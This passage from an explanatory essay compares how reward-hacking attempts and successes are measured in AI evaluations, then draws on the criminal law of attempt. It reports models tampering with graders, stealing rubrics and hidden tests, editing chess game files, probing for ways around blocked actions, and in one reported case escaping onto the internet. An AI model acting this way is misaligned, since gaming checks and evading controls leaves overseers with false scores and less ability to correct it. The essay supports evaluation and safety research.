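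Wong and colleagues had much better results with the same reward. Their penalty was equal to the reward for correctness, so a caught hack still received 0.5, and this kept hacking at about zero. The findings probably differ because Li and colleagues started with a model that had already learned to hack, while Wong and colleagues started with one that almost never tried. A penalty that neither encourages nor discourages hacking can keep it rare if it starts out rare.

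The stronger penalty in the last row is as far below the ordinary failure reward as a pass is above it. In the invented group, it changes the push from +9 to −9. Li and colleagues applied this penalty to every strict hack, again in three runs from the same checkpoint. Strict hacks disappeared from the late responses, and attempts fell to at most 0.12%.

Nothing in this treatment penalises a redundant attempt. In the invented group, each of the two correct responses with an attempt still has a positive advantage of +3.375. Training discourages attempts overall because the combined negative advantage of the six wrong responses with attempts now outweighs the combined positive advantage of the two correct ones. Attempts also become rarer on easy problems. Targeted audits start with problems where few responses pass and cut the reward only of wrong answers, yet attempts on the easiest third of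 the held-out problems fell to 0.02%. This is good evidence that redundant attempts and strict hacks come from one learned habit, since suppressing the strict hacks also removed the redundant attempts.

The penalty has to outweigh the reward from hacks that the monitor misses. Wong and colleagues describe a run in which the monitor was right 90% of the time. A strict hack then earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, and hacking emerged despite the penalty.

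A monitor that is less accurate at finding strict hacks can work better in training. Wong and colleagues also used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, which was only 80% accurate on strict hacks during training. With the penalty attached, hacking stayed at 0% with the probe but averaged 15% with a monitor that was 90% accurate and made its mistakes at random. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect precursors of hacking. If so, some of its apparent false alarms may have been correct answers accompanied by a tampering attempt, and penalising those would remove the reward that reinforces such attempts. The researchers did not check whether any of the false alarms were of this kind.

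Attempts may also be easier to recognise than strict hacks. When Wong and colleagues had another language model judge responses before training, it was 67% accurate at identifying strict hacks and 84% accurate at identifying hacks and attempts together. A judge can see an attempt in the response, but has to work out whether the program is wrong to recognise a strict hack.

All of these attempt counts come from Qwen3-4B, and mostly from one loophole. Li and colleagues found that random audits also failed in *Countdown-Code* with a three-billion-parameter model, but they counted attempts separately only on LeetCode. Wong and colleagues tried two other loopholes, in which the prompt showed the model the test function. Hacking spread there too, but they ran each only once. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When it explained that run_tests() raises an error if a test fails, the hacking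 rate was about 21% in a single run, compared with the usual 79%.

Results vary widely between training runs, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a workshop paper on the same coding environment, also stresses. In Li and colleagues' full audits, the ordinary failure reward left more tampering attempts than the stronger penalty in all three pairs of runs, but a statistical test across the pairs gave p = 0.24, so chance could produce a difference of that size. The evidence for a difference between targeted and random audits is much stronger. Attempts appeared in 0.12–0.39% of late responses under targeted audits and 83.67–94.53% under random audits, with three runs of each.

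EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes difficulty in using reinforcement learning to get Qwen 3 models to hack. The researchers suspect that these models do not readily carry hacking over from one coding problem to another. In their fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models did so much more readily. If the researchers are right about Qwen 3, redundant attempts could spread to easy problems more in other model families.

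The mix of training problems probably matters too. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a later paper on the LeetCode environment, reports that adding easier problems can reduce hacking. This fits the arithmetic above, since an attempt has no advantage over honest work on a problem the model can already solve. But strict hacks can fall without a fall in attempts, as the easiest third of Li and colleagues' problems shows.

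### Training on honest answers that came with thoughts of hacking

A redundant attempt is at least visible in the response. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) asked whether training could strengthen hacking even if every reinforced answer was honest.

They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, coding problems with visible test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, a program has to include a special case that returns the wrong output for that input. This is gaming rather than tampering by the mechanism criterion, because the model does not change the tests. For each problem, the model wrote some reasoning and then a final program.

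The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if that required special exceptions, and 28% of its answers were hacks. They then sampled ten answers per problem, kept only honest ones and inspected the results by hand, which left 146 examples. Finally, they fine-tuned the model to imitate these examples, but without the instruction that had encouraged hacking. They call removing the instruction re-contextualization.

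The fine-tuned model hacked more than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the encouraging instruction during training, the same honest answers made the model hack less, as one would expect.

Their explanation is that the training reinforced the reasoning as well as the answers. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In one example it considered adding an exception to get around the faulty test, then decided to write the correct logic first. Training without the instruction taught the model to think about passing the tests unprompted. As with redundant attempts, every outcome was correct, and training reinforced everything that led to it.

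Subliminal learning is another possible explanation. Models can pass on traits through training data that looks unrelated to those traits, though this tends to work only between copies of the same model. To see how much this contributed, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Afterwards, GPT-4o hacked more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hacked less. But every model hacked more after re-contextualized training than after ordinary training on the same answers, so subliminal learning cannot be the whole explanation.

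The results for GPT-4.1 also show that the effect is limited. A model that already hacks often mostly learns to be honest from honest examples. The extra thinking about tests seems to outweigh the honest endings only in a model that seldom hacks.

This is weaker evidence about redundant attempts than the LeetCode experiments, because the researchers used imitation instead of reinforcement learning and changed the prompt between writing the answers and training on them, which they call re-contextualization. They say re-contextualization is almost certainly not why leading models hack, and they confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. Azarbal describes the reverse method, in which a model writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and then trains on them under a more permissive one.

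The most useful missing experiment would be to train on the final programs without the reasoning. If hacking still increased, the reasoning could not be the cause. Several readers suggested this when the work appeared, and Azarbal agreed it would be valuable.

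## Blocked and botched attempts in tests of AI agents

The grader in the LeetCode experiments was unprotected, so a model that tried to replace it usually succeeded. Researchers who test finished agents often lock the grader or hide the tests, and many attempts to cheat then fail. The published figures include those failures only if the researchers decided to count them.

### An evaluation script that no longer counts

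Atinafu and Cohen ran the same agents with the evaluation code locked and unlocked. Their benchmark has three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying small photographs and judging the sentiment of sentences. The agent proposes edits to the training and evaluation scripts, and the benchmark's software applies them, trains the model and reports a score. Atinafu and Cohen prompted the agent to improve the score, without telling it to tamper with anything.

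Two agent designs each ran on two small open language models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a Qwen model (7 billion). Each language model had 240 runs in each of four regimes, with 40 runs per task for each design. The regimes differ in whether the agent's edits can affect the reported score and whether its training code can read the test data.

| Regime | Edits can affect the score | Training can read test data | Compromised runs |
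|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Yes | Yes | 50% |
| Test data protected | Yes | No | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | No | Yes | 0% |
| Both protected | No | No | 0% |

The agents tried to change the evaluation in 50% of runs, counting any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, whatever the agent intended. The compromise rate in the unlocked regimes was also 50%, so practically every attempt there worked, and the reported scores were often well above the true ones.

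Locking removes the gap between observed and true reward because the software computes the score from its own clean copy of the code. The agent can still write its patch, and the software still applies it to the workspace, so the lock gives the agent no reason to refrain from tampering. In the four-factor product, locking sets s, the chance that interference takes effect, to 0 but does not change a, the chance that the agent tries.

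Atinafu and Cohen write in their abstract that locking eliminates tampering attempts, but their results support only the narrower claim that it eliminates compromise.

The tests record attempts to read the test data during training more fully than attempts to alter the evaluator. Where a regime forbids such reads, the software blocks and logs them. The tests also include a scripted attacker that always tries to read the test data and alter the evaluator. With both protections on, the results table lists the attacker's reads as successful in 0% of runs and blocked in 100%. For attempts to alter the evaluator, the table gives only a 0% success rate, with no column for blocked attempts.

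Another control agent made no edits. In the open regime, its reported and true scores still disagreed in 7 of 120 runs with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen. Atinafu and Cohen rightly called these runs inconclusive, because they count a run as compromised only with evidence of an edit or a forbidden read. None of the control runs produced a false alarm, but because this agent edited nothing, its runs do not measure how often the benchmark would flag an agent that changed the evaluation script for an innocent reason.

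The even 50% attempt rate is suspicious. Each of the two agent designs supplied half of the runs, and the rate was 50% for both language models, although one is about six times the size of the other. We would see this if one design always edited the evaluator and the other never did. Atinafu and Cohen publish no breakdown by design, so this is a guess. If it is right, the attempt rate reflects the design of the two agents and is little evidence of what TinyLlama or Qwen tends to do. The 240 runs would then be closer to two observations, and the usual margin of error, about six percentage points either way, would mean very little.

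### Failed attempts by stronger models

Stronger models also attempt to cheat at high rates when a task is hard. MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research groups Epoch AI and METR, asks a model to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, the benchmark covers 25 programs, and a solution must reproduce the original's output exactly, including on hidden tests. An agent that obtained those tests could write a program that only returned the expected answers.

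METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to reward hack in about 80% of its runs on an early version of these tasks. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, quotes this figure from METR's risk report for February and March 2026 and adds that the model tried elaborate ways to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. Stealing a rubric does not change the scoring process, so much of this was cheating but not tampering by the mechanism criterion.

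Rogero does not say how many of these attempts succeeded, and the number can't be calculated from the attempt rate. The share of runs with a reward gap from cheating could be anywhere from zero, if no attempt worked, to 80%, if every attempt worked and the honest solutions would have failed.

Anthropic published the numbers of successful and failed attempts for another test, BrowseComp, which asks a model to find obscure facts on the web. In some runs, Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark its question came from, then looked online for the answer key and tried to decode it. Rogero reports that two attempts succeeded and sixteen failed. Someone who looked only for unearned scores would miss the sixteen runs in which the model tried to do the same thing and failed.

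Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had a second model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems. The reviewer judged that 63% of the successful solutions had retrieved a known fix instead of deriving one. Counting only among successes is a good way to find out how far to trust them, but it leaves out every run in which the model looked for the published fix and didn't find it, or found it and couldn't get it to work. The pass-only count for ordinary coding problems in *Countdown-Code* also leaves out failed attempts.

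Agents can also respond to a block by trying to get around it. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, the site where many of these fixes are published, its agents tried other commands. Rogero describes a much more serious case at OpenAI, where models in training exploited an internal software system for over two months and eventually gained administrator control. The company discovered this in early July 2026, revoked the models' access, patched the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked the model repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests.

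In these cases the agents could see that something had stopped them. Atinafu and Cohen's lock gives no such sign, because an agent can edit its copy of the evaluation script without getting an error. An agent that sees it has been blocked may try ten more routes, but all eleven attempts count as one in a per-run rate. To measure persistence, researchers have to count attempts as well as runs, and report whether the agent could tell that an earlier attempt had failed.

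Attempt rates also depend on the tasks. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. An early version of a very hard benchmark is therefore likely to prompt many attempts, so the 80% figure is not an estimate of how often Opus 4.6 would cheat on ordinary work.

The prompt also affects how often a model hacks, though not always as the prompt's author intends. Rogero reproduces a 2025 METR table in which a model hacked 80% of the time both with the original prompt and when told not to cheat. When METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended, the rate was 95%.

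### Chess against an engine the model cannot beat

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told language models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than they are. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) gives figures from the study's August 2025 revision. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces, and won no games without hacking. The earlier o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs.

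Chess is a convenient setting because honest play almost never wins. Nearly every hacked win is therefore one the model would not otherwise have had, so u is close to 1. The model also always has the opportunity to hack, so o is close to 1 as well. By recording both attempts and hacked wins, a researcher can use the remaining factors, a and s, to measure how willing a model is to cheat separately from how good it is at cheating. A model's written reasoning can add an earlier stage, in which it plans to edit the file but never runs the command.

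According to press reports when the study first came out in February 2025, o1-preview attempted hacks in 37% of games and succeeded in 6% of all games, so about five in six attempts failed. The revision changed the attempt rate by only one percentage point.

"Hacked" could refer to attempts or to wins. If o3's 88% is a rate of attempts, o3 tried to hack about 2.4 times as often as o1-preview, which would mainly reflect a stronger tendency to cheat. If it is a rate of hacked wins, o3 succeeded nearly 15 times as often as o1-preview, whose rate was 6%, and much of the difference could be skill. The second comparison is rough because the 6% comes from the earlier version.

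A follow-up study that merged attempts and successes into one category would lose this information. If a later model "hacked" 30% of games, that figure would be modestly lower than o1-preview's rate of attempts but five times its rate of successes. If the study counted failed hacks too, a model whose hacks always failed would look the same as one whose hacks always worked, although only the second produced false results.

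### Impossible tasks scored by passes

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tests AI agents on programming tasks that they cannot pass by following the written description. The researchers took coding problems from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the descriptions. For example, if the description asks for a function that adds two numbers, a changed test might require 2 + 2 to give 5. The cheating rate is the share of these tasks that an agent passes.

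The design has the advantage that nobody needs to judge what the agent was trying to do. Any pass is undeserved by the intended standard, the written description, so r̂ = 1 and ṙ = 0. An agent can pass by editing the tests, which is tampering, or by adding a special case for the faulty test, which is gaming. A redundant attempt cannot occur, because honest work never earns the reward.

But an agent that tries to cheat and fails gets the same zero as an agent that follows the description and accepts the failing test. If the test file is read-only, an agent can spend a whole run trying to overwrite it and still count as honest. The pass rate measures the attempt rate times the success rate of those attempts (a × s), so it can understate how often agents try to cheat.

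The hypothetical weak and strong agents described earlier, which left gaps on 2.1% and 4.5% of ordinary tasks, illustrate the effect. On impossible tasks, u rises to 1 for both, so their cheating rates would be 3% (0.6 × 0.05) and 9% (0.1 × 0.9). Using impossible tasks removes one source of error but widens the difference between the two rates, which is misleading because the weak agent still attempts tampering six times as often.

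This may help explain why researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero finds the evidence mixed. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found the same, except for Anthropic's Claude models, and Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in *SpecBench*. These studies used different measures: a cheating rate among successful solutions, a pass rate on impossible tasks, and a gap between visible and hidden tests. Each responds differently as models become more skilled. The pass rate on impossible tasks could rise with capability even if every model tried to cheat equally often, because more capable models botch fewer attempts. The *SpecBench* gap could fall at the same time, since it also includes ordinary bad engineering.

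A falling cheating rate is also hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes failed attempts. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If the rate includes failed attempts, the fall is good evidence that the models try less often. If it counts only successes, better security in the test environment could also explain the fall.

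### Rules for scoring an attempt

A researcher who finds an attempt must decide how to score the run. The simplest rule is to ignore the attempt and keep the recorded score. The researcher can also count the run as a failure, drop it from the data, or score the work with tests the agent hasn't altered and report the attempt separately. The table applies these four rules to the coding agent described earlier.

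| Rule | Successful tampering | Blocked or botched | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the recorded score | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Count as a failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop the run | – | – | – |
| Report separately | 0, attempt noted | 0, attempt noted | 1, attempt noted |

An agent that makes a blocked or botched attempt to cheat and doesn't solve the problem scores 0 anyway, so counting cheating as failure adds no penalty. If the agent did solve the problem, the same rule turns a deserved 1 into a 0. Researchers need a separate record of attempts to distinguish a blocked agent from an honest one that failed.

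The choice can greatly change a headline figure. METR's best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human expert before a model is expected to complete it only half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, then fits a curve that predicts its success from the length of the task. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Before fitting the curve, METR searches the runs for reward hacks using language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

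This is a correction for most models, but it largely determined the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
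|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same runs give horizons that differ by a factor of more than 20. METR does not consider any of the three robust, and it regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research work.

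An invented example shows why the horizon moves so much. Suppose a model makes 100 runs at tasks of one length. It passes honestly in 40, fails honestly in 30, and cheats to get a pass in 30. Its success rate is 40% if we count the cheating runs as failures, 57% if we drop them and 70% if we count them as passes. The horizon is the task length at which the success curve crosses 50%, so this length is beyond the horizon at the first rate and within it at the other two. If there are few longer tasks to fit the curve to, the crossing point can move a long way.

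Dropping runs assumes that the remaining runs resemble the ones removed, which won't be true if a model cheats mainly when it is stuck. In Sol's case, dropping the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

When some attempts to cheat fail, dropping the cheating runs can give a higher score than accepting every recorded result, even though dropping them is supposed to be the more cautious rule. Suppose only 10 of the 30 cheating runs in the example passed. Accepting every result now gives 50%, while dropping the cheating runs still gives 57%. Dropping gives the higher score because it also removes the 20 runs in which the model cheated and still failed. Under this rule, an agent could raise its measured capability by trying and failing to cheat on problems it was going to fail anyway.

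METR's wording leaves some doubt about whether it counts such runs as cheating. It defines cheating as behaviour by which a model "improves evaluation performance" through bugs or forbidden strategies. Read literally, this excludes an exploit that achieved nothing, although METR also speaks of "cheating attempts". Whether these runs count affects the cheating rate and would affect the middle row of the table. It does not affect the time horizon under METR's standard rule, since a failed exploit that leaves the task unsolved scores zero either way.

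Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible of the three rules for estimating a time horizon, because it credits the model only with work done as instructed. It probably underestimates the horizon, since a model that cheats on a task might have completed it without cheating. It also leaves out the skill that a successful exploit requires.

Reporting attempts separately distinguishes what a model tries to do from what it can do, and it requires two kinds of measurement. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) uses both on programming problems where agents can easily write in the expected answers or edit the test files. Held-out tests check whether the submitted program works, while a language model and a check for edited test files detect hacking directly. An edit to a test file therefore counts whether or not the program passes. The held-out tests added little to the language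 model's judgement, at least in clear cases.

METR follows a similar principle when it describes individual incidents. It rates each one on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and on what the agent did to avoid detection. An agent can score high on both scales even if its attempt achieves nothing.

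## What criminal law counts as an attempt

English law defines murder by its outcome and has a separate offence for attempting it. *Conspiracy and Attempts* (2009), a report by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives an example. Two people set fire to a house at night to kill someone they believe is inside, but their intended victim is already dead. They have not committed murder, because they did not cause a death, but they are guilty of attempted murder.

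That offence has two elements. The person must intend to commit the crime, and must do something that goes far enough towards it.

### Intention and act

In England and Wales, section 1 of the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* applies to anyone who intends to commit an offence and does an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to committing it. The section covers most serious crimes.

The American counterpart is the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and scholars, wrote for US states to adapt. Section 5.01, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, gives three ways to commit an attempt. A person can do something that would be the complete crime if the circumstances were as they believe, such as buying goods they wrongly believe are stolen. They can do something meant or expected to cause the forbidden result without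 any further act, such as firing at someone and missing. Or they can take a "substantial step" in a plan to commit the crime, such as breaking into a building to steal from it.

An attempt can require a more specific intention than the completed crime does. As Ireland's Law Reform Commission explains in its *Consultation Paper on Inchoate Offences*, someone who shoots a person intending only serious injury commits murder if the victim dies, but not attempted murder if the victim lives, because attempted murder requires an intention to kill. Recklessness, at least about the result, is not enough either. By this standard, a coding agent that carelessly crashes the grader has not attempted to tamper with it.

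It is harder to decide whether someone has attempted a side effect of what they set out to do. Suppose someone plants a bomb on an airliner to collect insurance money. The aim is fraud, and the deaths are a practically certain side effect. If the bomb fails to go off, people would ordinarily say the bomber tried to commit fraud rather than murder. The Commission nevertheless recommended treating such consequences as intended, because this bomber is hardly less culpable than a terrorist. An agent that deletes a slow test to save time, knowing that its broken program will then pass, is in a similar position.

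The person only has to intend an act that is against the law, and does not have to think of it as a crime. An agent could therefore meet this requirement without ever describing its own edit as tampering.

### Where preparation ends

Most crimes take several steps, and lawyers disagree about which step turns preparation into an attempt. The facts of an English case, R v Campbell, show how the main tests differ. Police stopped a man just outside the post office he meant to rob. He was carrying a fake gun, sunglasses and a note threatening the staff. In this table, the result for the English test is the court's actual ruling, and the others are what each test would probably give.

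| Test | What the person must have done | The man at the post office door |
|---|---|---|
| First act | Anything towards the crime | Attempt |
| Substantial step | A significant part of the plan, strongly supporting a criminal purpose | Probably an attempt |
| Unequivocal act | Something with no plausible innocent purpose | Probably an attempt |
| Proximity | Come close to completing the crime | Arguable either way |
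| More than merely preparatory | Gone beyond getting ready | Not an attempt |
| Last act | The final thing that depended on the person | Not an attempt |

The first-act and last-act tests are the extremes. Under a first-act test, a man who looks up strangulation methods online, intending to strangle his wife, has already attempted murder. A strict last-act test has the opposite problem. There would be almost no such thing as attempted theft, because the last act of stealing something also completes the theft.

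The proximity test is a compromise. American courts often call their version "dangerous proximity", and some weigh the seriousness of the threatened harm as well as how close the person came to causing it. The test is flexible because its wording is vague. In one Irish case, a midwife reported births that had not happened, but she stood to gain only if her cases for the year exceeded 25. The Supreme Court held that each false report was close enough to obtaining money by false pretences to count as an attempt. The Law Reform Commission points out that the judges could just as reasonably have decided the opposite, since she might have needed many more reports and most of a year to get any money. The Commission still recommended the proximity test because it had the least serious problems.

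The legal treatise section *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* explains that the substantial-step test looks at what the person has already done instead of how much remains. The Code lists conduct that can qualify, including lying in wait for a victim, scouting the planned location of the crime, and possessing materials for the crime near that location without a lawful purpose. Each counts only if it is "strongly corroborative" of a criminal purpose. The man at the post office door had his materials with him and was close to using them.

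The unequivocal-act test comes from Sir John Salmond, a New Zealand judge, who thought an attempt should show its criminal purpose through the act itself. The usual objection is the case of a man kneeling beside a stack of corn with a pipe in his mouth and matches in his hand, who may be about to light either the pipe or the corn. Even if he later confesses that he meant to burn the corn, his act is not an attempt under Salmond's test, because the confession is not part of the act. The test measures how clearly an act reveals its purpose, which has little to do with how close the act comes to the crime. The man's purpose is still unclear a second before the fire, though a much earlier step can be unmistakable in other cases. New Zealand abolished the test by statute in 1961.

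English courts have struggled to apply the phrase "more than merely preparatory". In R v Geddes, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of an intruder found in a boys' school lavatory with a large knife, rope and masking tape, because he had only got himself ready to capture a boy. In R v Tosti, the same court upheld the convictions of men who ran off when someone saw them examining the padlock on a barn door, with metal-cutting equipment hidden in a nearby hedge. The Law Commission thought Geddes was wrong. Under the reasoning in Geddes, a man who creeps up behind his victim to strangle her would not be guilty of attempted murder if a police officer grabbed his hands just before they reached her neck. But the Commission did not want attempts to include buying a knife that the buyer plans to store for some days before using.

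Part of the disagreement is about policing. If the law says an attempt begins late, police who want a conviction have to wait while the danger grows. An earlier starting point lets them step in sooner, but they will also arrest people who would have changed their minds.

### Attempts that could not succeed

A person can do everything they planned and still have no chance of success. While visiting India, Pyare Shivpuri agreed to receive a suitcase of drugs in England and distribute them for £1,000. He believed the packages contained heroin or cannabis, but analysis showed that the powder was snuff or a similar harmless vegetable matter. In *Regina -v- Shivpuri* (1986), the House of Lords upheld his convictions for attempting to deal in and harbour illegally imported drugs. Under section 1 of the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, impossibility is no defence, and a person's intention depends on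 the facts as that person believed them to be.

A year earlier, the same court had decided a similar case the other way. In Anderton v Ryan, a woman bought a video recorder that she believed was stolen. The court assumed it was not stolen and held that she had not attempted to handle stolen goods, because her purchase was "objectively innocent". Lord Bridge had written one of the main opinions in that case, and in Shivpuri's he concluded that he had been wrong. Any attempt that fails to produce a crime is objectively innocent in this sense. A man who stabs his own bolster, believing it is his enemy asleep in bed, has attempted murder. If he knows it is a bolster, he has done nothing wrong, although only his intention is different.

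Under this rule, a man who takes his own umbrella from a stand, thinking it belongs to someone else and meaning to steal it, is guilty of attempted theft. The Law Commission accepted this odd result in 1980 because it thought nobody would realistically prosecute him.

*People v. Kong*, a much older case decided by the California Supreme Court in 1892, separates willingness to injure someone from the ability to do it. A policeman had secretly bored a hole in the roof of Lee Kong's building to look for illegal gambling. Kong learned of the hole and fired at it one night, believing the policeman was there, but the policeman was at a different spot on the roof. Kong was charged with assault with intent to murder. California defined an assault as an unlawful attempt to injure someone, coupled with a "present ability" to do it.

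The judges readily found an attempt, since Kong had fired intending to kill. They also found present ability, because the gun was loaded and the policeman was within range. They said an attacker with an unloaded gun would lack that ability, however obvious the attempt. So California's offence of assault, unlike an ordinary attempt, depended partly on whether the attacker could have succeeded.

A mistake about the law is different from a mistake about the facts. Futility Closet (2020) describes the case of Taaffe, who brought packages into England. He thought they contained currency and that importing currency was illegal. Importing currency was legal, but the packages contained cannabis. The prosecution charged him with the completed offence of knowingly evading an import ban, not an attempt. In *Regina v Taaffe*, the House of Lords held that a court had to judge him on the facts as he believed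 them to be. Importing currency would not have evaded any ban, so he was not guilty.

The law of attempt has the same limit. Under Section 1, courts judge people on the facts as they believed them to be, but apply the actual law. Shivpuri was wrong about his powder but right that importing heroin was a crime, so the deal he imagined was criminal. The deal Taaffe imagined was legal, though he thought it was a crime. The philosopher R. A. Duff, in a passage that Futility Closet quotes, observes that Taaffe would clearly have been guilty of an attempt if courts also judged people by their own beliefs about the law.

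German law also starts from the offender's beliefs. Under section 22 of its Penal Code, a person attempts a crime when, as he understands what he is doing, he moves directly towards committing it. Nobody has to be in danger, so firing at an empty bed can be attempted murder. If the plan was hopeless because the offender was grossly ignorant of how the world works, the act is still an attempt, but section 23 lets the court reduce the sentence or impose none. The Law Reform Commission treats section 22 as a fairly pure first-act test. That seems doubtful, since the word "directly" suggests something closer to a proximity test.

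### Changing one's mind, and planning for a contingency

The Code allows a defence of renunciation to someone who begins an attempt but then gives up the crime or prevents it, if the change of mind is complete and voluntary. The change of mind is not voluntary if the person stopped because detection had become more likely or the crime had become harder to carry out. It is not complete if the person is only waiting for a better moment or has switched to a similar target. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Voluntary Abandonment as a Defense to Attempt* (2015) notes that many jurisdictions recognise such a defence. Section 1 of the English Act does not include one.

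Suppose the coding agent replaces the failing check, then restores the original. Observed and true reward are equal, and the log contains two changes that cancel out. Restoring the check would count as renunciation if the agent did it because the user would not want the check changed, but not if it did it because it noticed a monitor recording its commands. An agent that stops after getting a permission error has no defence either, because it stopped only when tampering became harder.

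Other intentions depend on something that may never happen. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), Holloway and an armed accomplice followed drivers until they parked, and the accomplice threatened to shoot them unless they handed over their keys. The federal carjacking statute required an intent to cause death or serious bodily harm. The accomplice testified that they had planned not to hurt anyone, but that he would have used the gun if a driver had given him a "hard time". The US Supreme Court held, seven to two, that an intent to harm the driver if necessary was enough.

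The men had taken the cars, so the case was not about attempt, but the same issue arises whenever a plan is conditional. A footnote in the majority opinion quotes the Model Penal Code's general rule that a conditional purpose counts unless the condition removes the harm the law is trying to prevent. Under this rule, an agent's intent to edit a test only if the user gives permission would not count, because permission removes the harm, but an intent to edit it only if the agent's own repair fails would count.

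Justice Scalia, dissenting, argued that people do not normally say they intend something they hope will not happen. If a friend is seriously ill, nobody says "I intend to go to his funeral next week". He also described a man who buys cocaine for his own use and reassures his wife that he could resell it if they ever needed money. On the majority's theory, the man might be guilty of possessing it with intent to distribute, although he never sold any or expected to. Scalia also objected on practical grounds that juries would have to work out what a defendant would have done in a situation that never arose and that he may never have thought about.

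### Why the law punishes people who fail

One justification for punishing attempts is that the offender is dangerous, because someone who has tried once may try again. According to *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, the Code's premise is that someone who takes a substantial step towards a planned crime is dangerous enough for the state to intervene, even if the crime is still some way off.

Another justification is that the offender is culpable. An Irish judge, sentencing a man for attempted murder in 2007, did not see why the man should avoid a life sentence merely because he was a bad shot. The Law Reform Commission says more generally that people who do their best to commit a crime are no less blameworthy if they fail.

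These justifications can apply to different degrees in the same case. Someone who tries to kill an enemy by sticking pins in a doll may be as culpable as a poisoner but is much less dangerous, at least until he tries another method. A clumsy burglar who keeps failing may be dangerous mainly because he will improve.

The culpability argument raises a wider puzzle about luck. In *Moral Luck*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel observed that whether someone is guilty of murder or only attempted murder can depend on whether the victim was wearing a bulletproof vest, or whether a bird flew into the path of the bullet, neither of which the attacker controls. If people are to blame only for what they control, an attacker who fails seems as blameworthy as one who succeeds, and a lighter sentence for the one who fails is hard to justify.

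Gideon Yaffe's *Attempts* (2010) gives a more direct argument for making attempts criminal. Yaffe argues that if the state is justified in prohibiting some conduct, it is also justified in prohibiting attempts at it. Someone who tries to commit a crime is guided by an intention that commits him to every part of it, so his practical reasoning already has the flaw that would have justified punishing him if he had succeeded. This argument shows only that attempts may be criminal, not whether they deserve the same sentence as completed crimes.

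Duff has defended one of several arguments for punishing completed crimes more than failed attempts. He argues that actual harm affects what a person has to answer for. A murderer has to answer for a death, but when an attempt fails, everyone, including the would-be murderer, has reason to be relieved that the victim is alive. A lighter sentence can express that difference without treating the attempt as trivial.

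David Lewis suggested another defence in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). He imagined a system in which everyone convicted of trying to kill someone draws straws, and only those who draw a short straw get the heavier sentence. This might be strange, but it would not obviously be unfair, because each offender would face the same risk. Lewis argued that our actual practice resembles such a lottery, with the victim's death in place of the short straw. He did not think this settled whether the practice was just.

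Another argument for punishing failed attempts less severely than completed crimes is that, if both carried the same sentence, someone who had shot and missed would have less reason not to shoot again.

The arguments about sentencing are of little use to an evaluator of AI systems, because they concern what an offender deserves or how to deter future crimes. But the point about luck also applies to predicting an agent's behavior. If an agent's edit failed because a network connection happened to drop, its next one could easily work, so treating the failure as reassuring would lead to a poor forecast.

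### The coding agent under these rules

To apply the law of attempt to the coding agent, we first have to decide what the completed offence is. We assume the designer's rule is that an agent must not obtain unearned reward by interfering with its tests. We also assume the agent has beliefs and intentions in whatever sense the law requires, although researchers are still studying how to define intent formally for algorithms.

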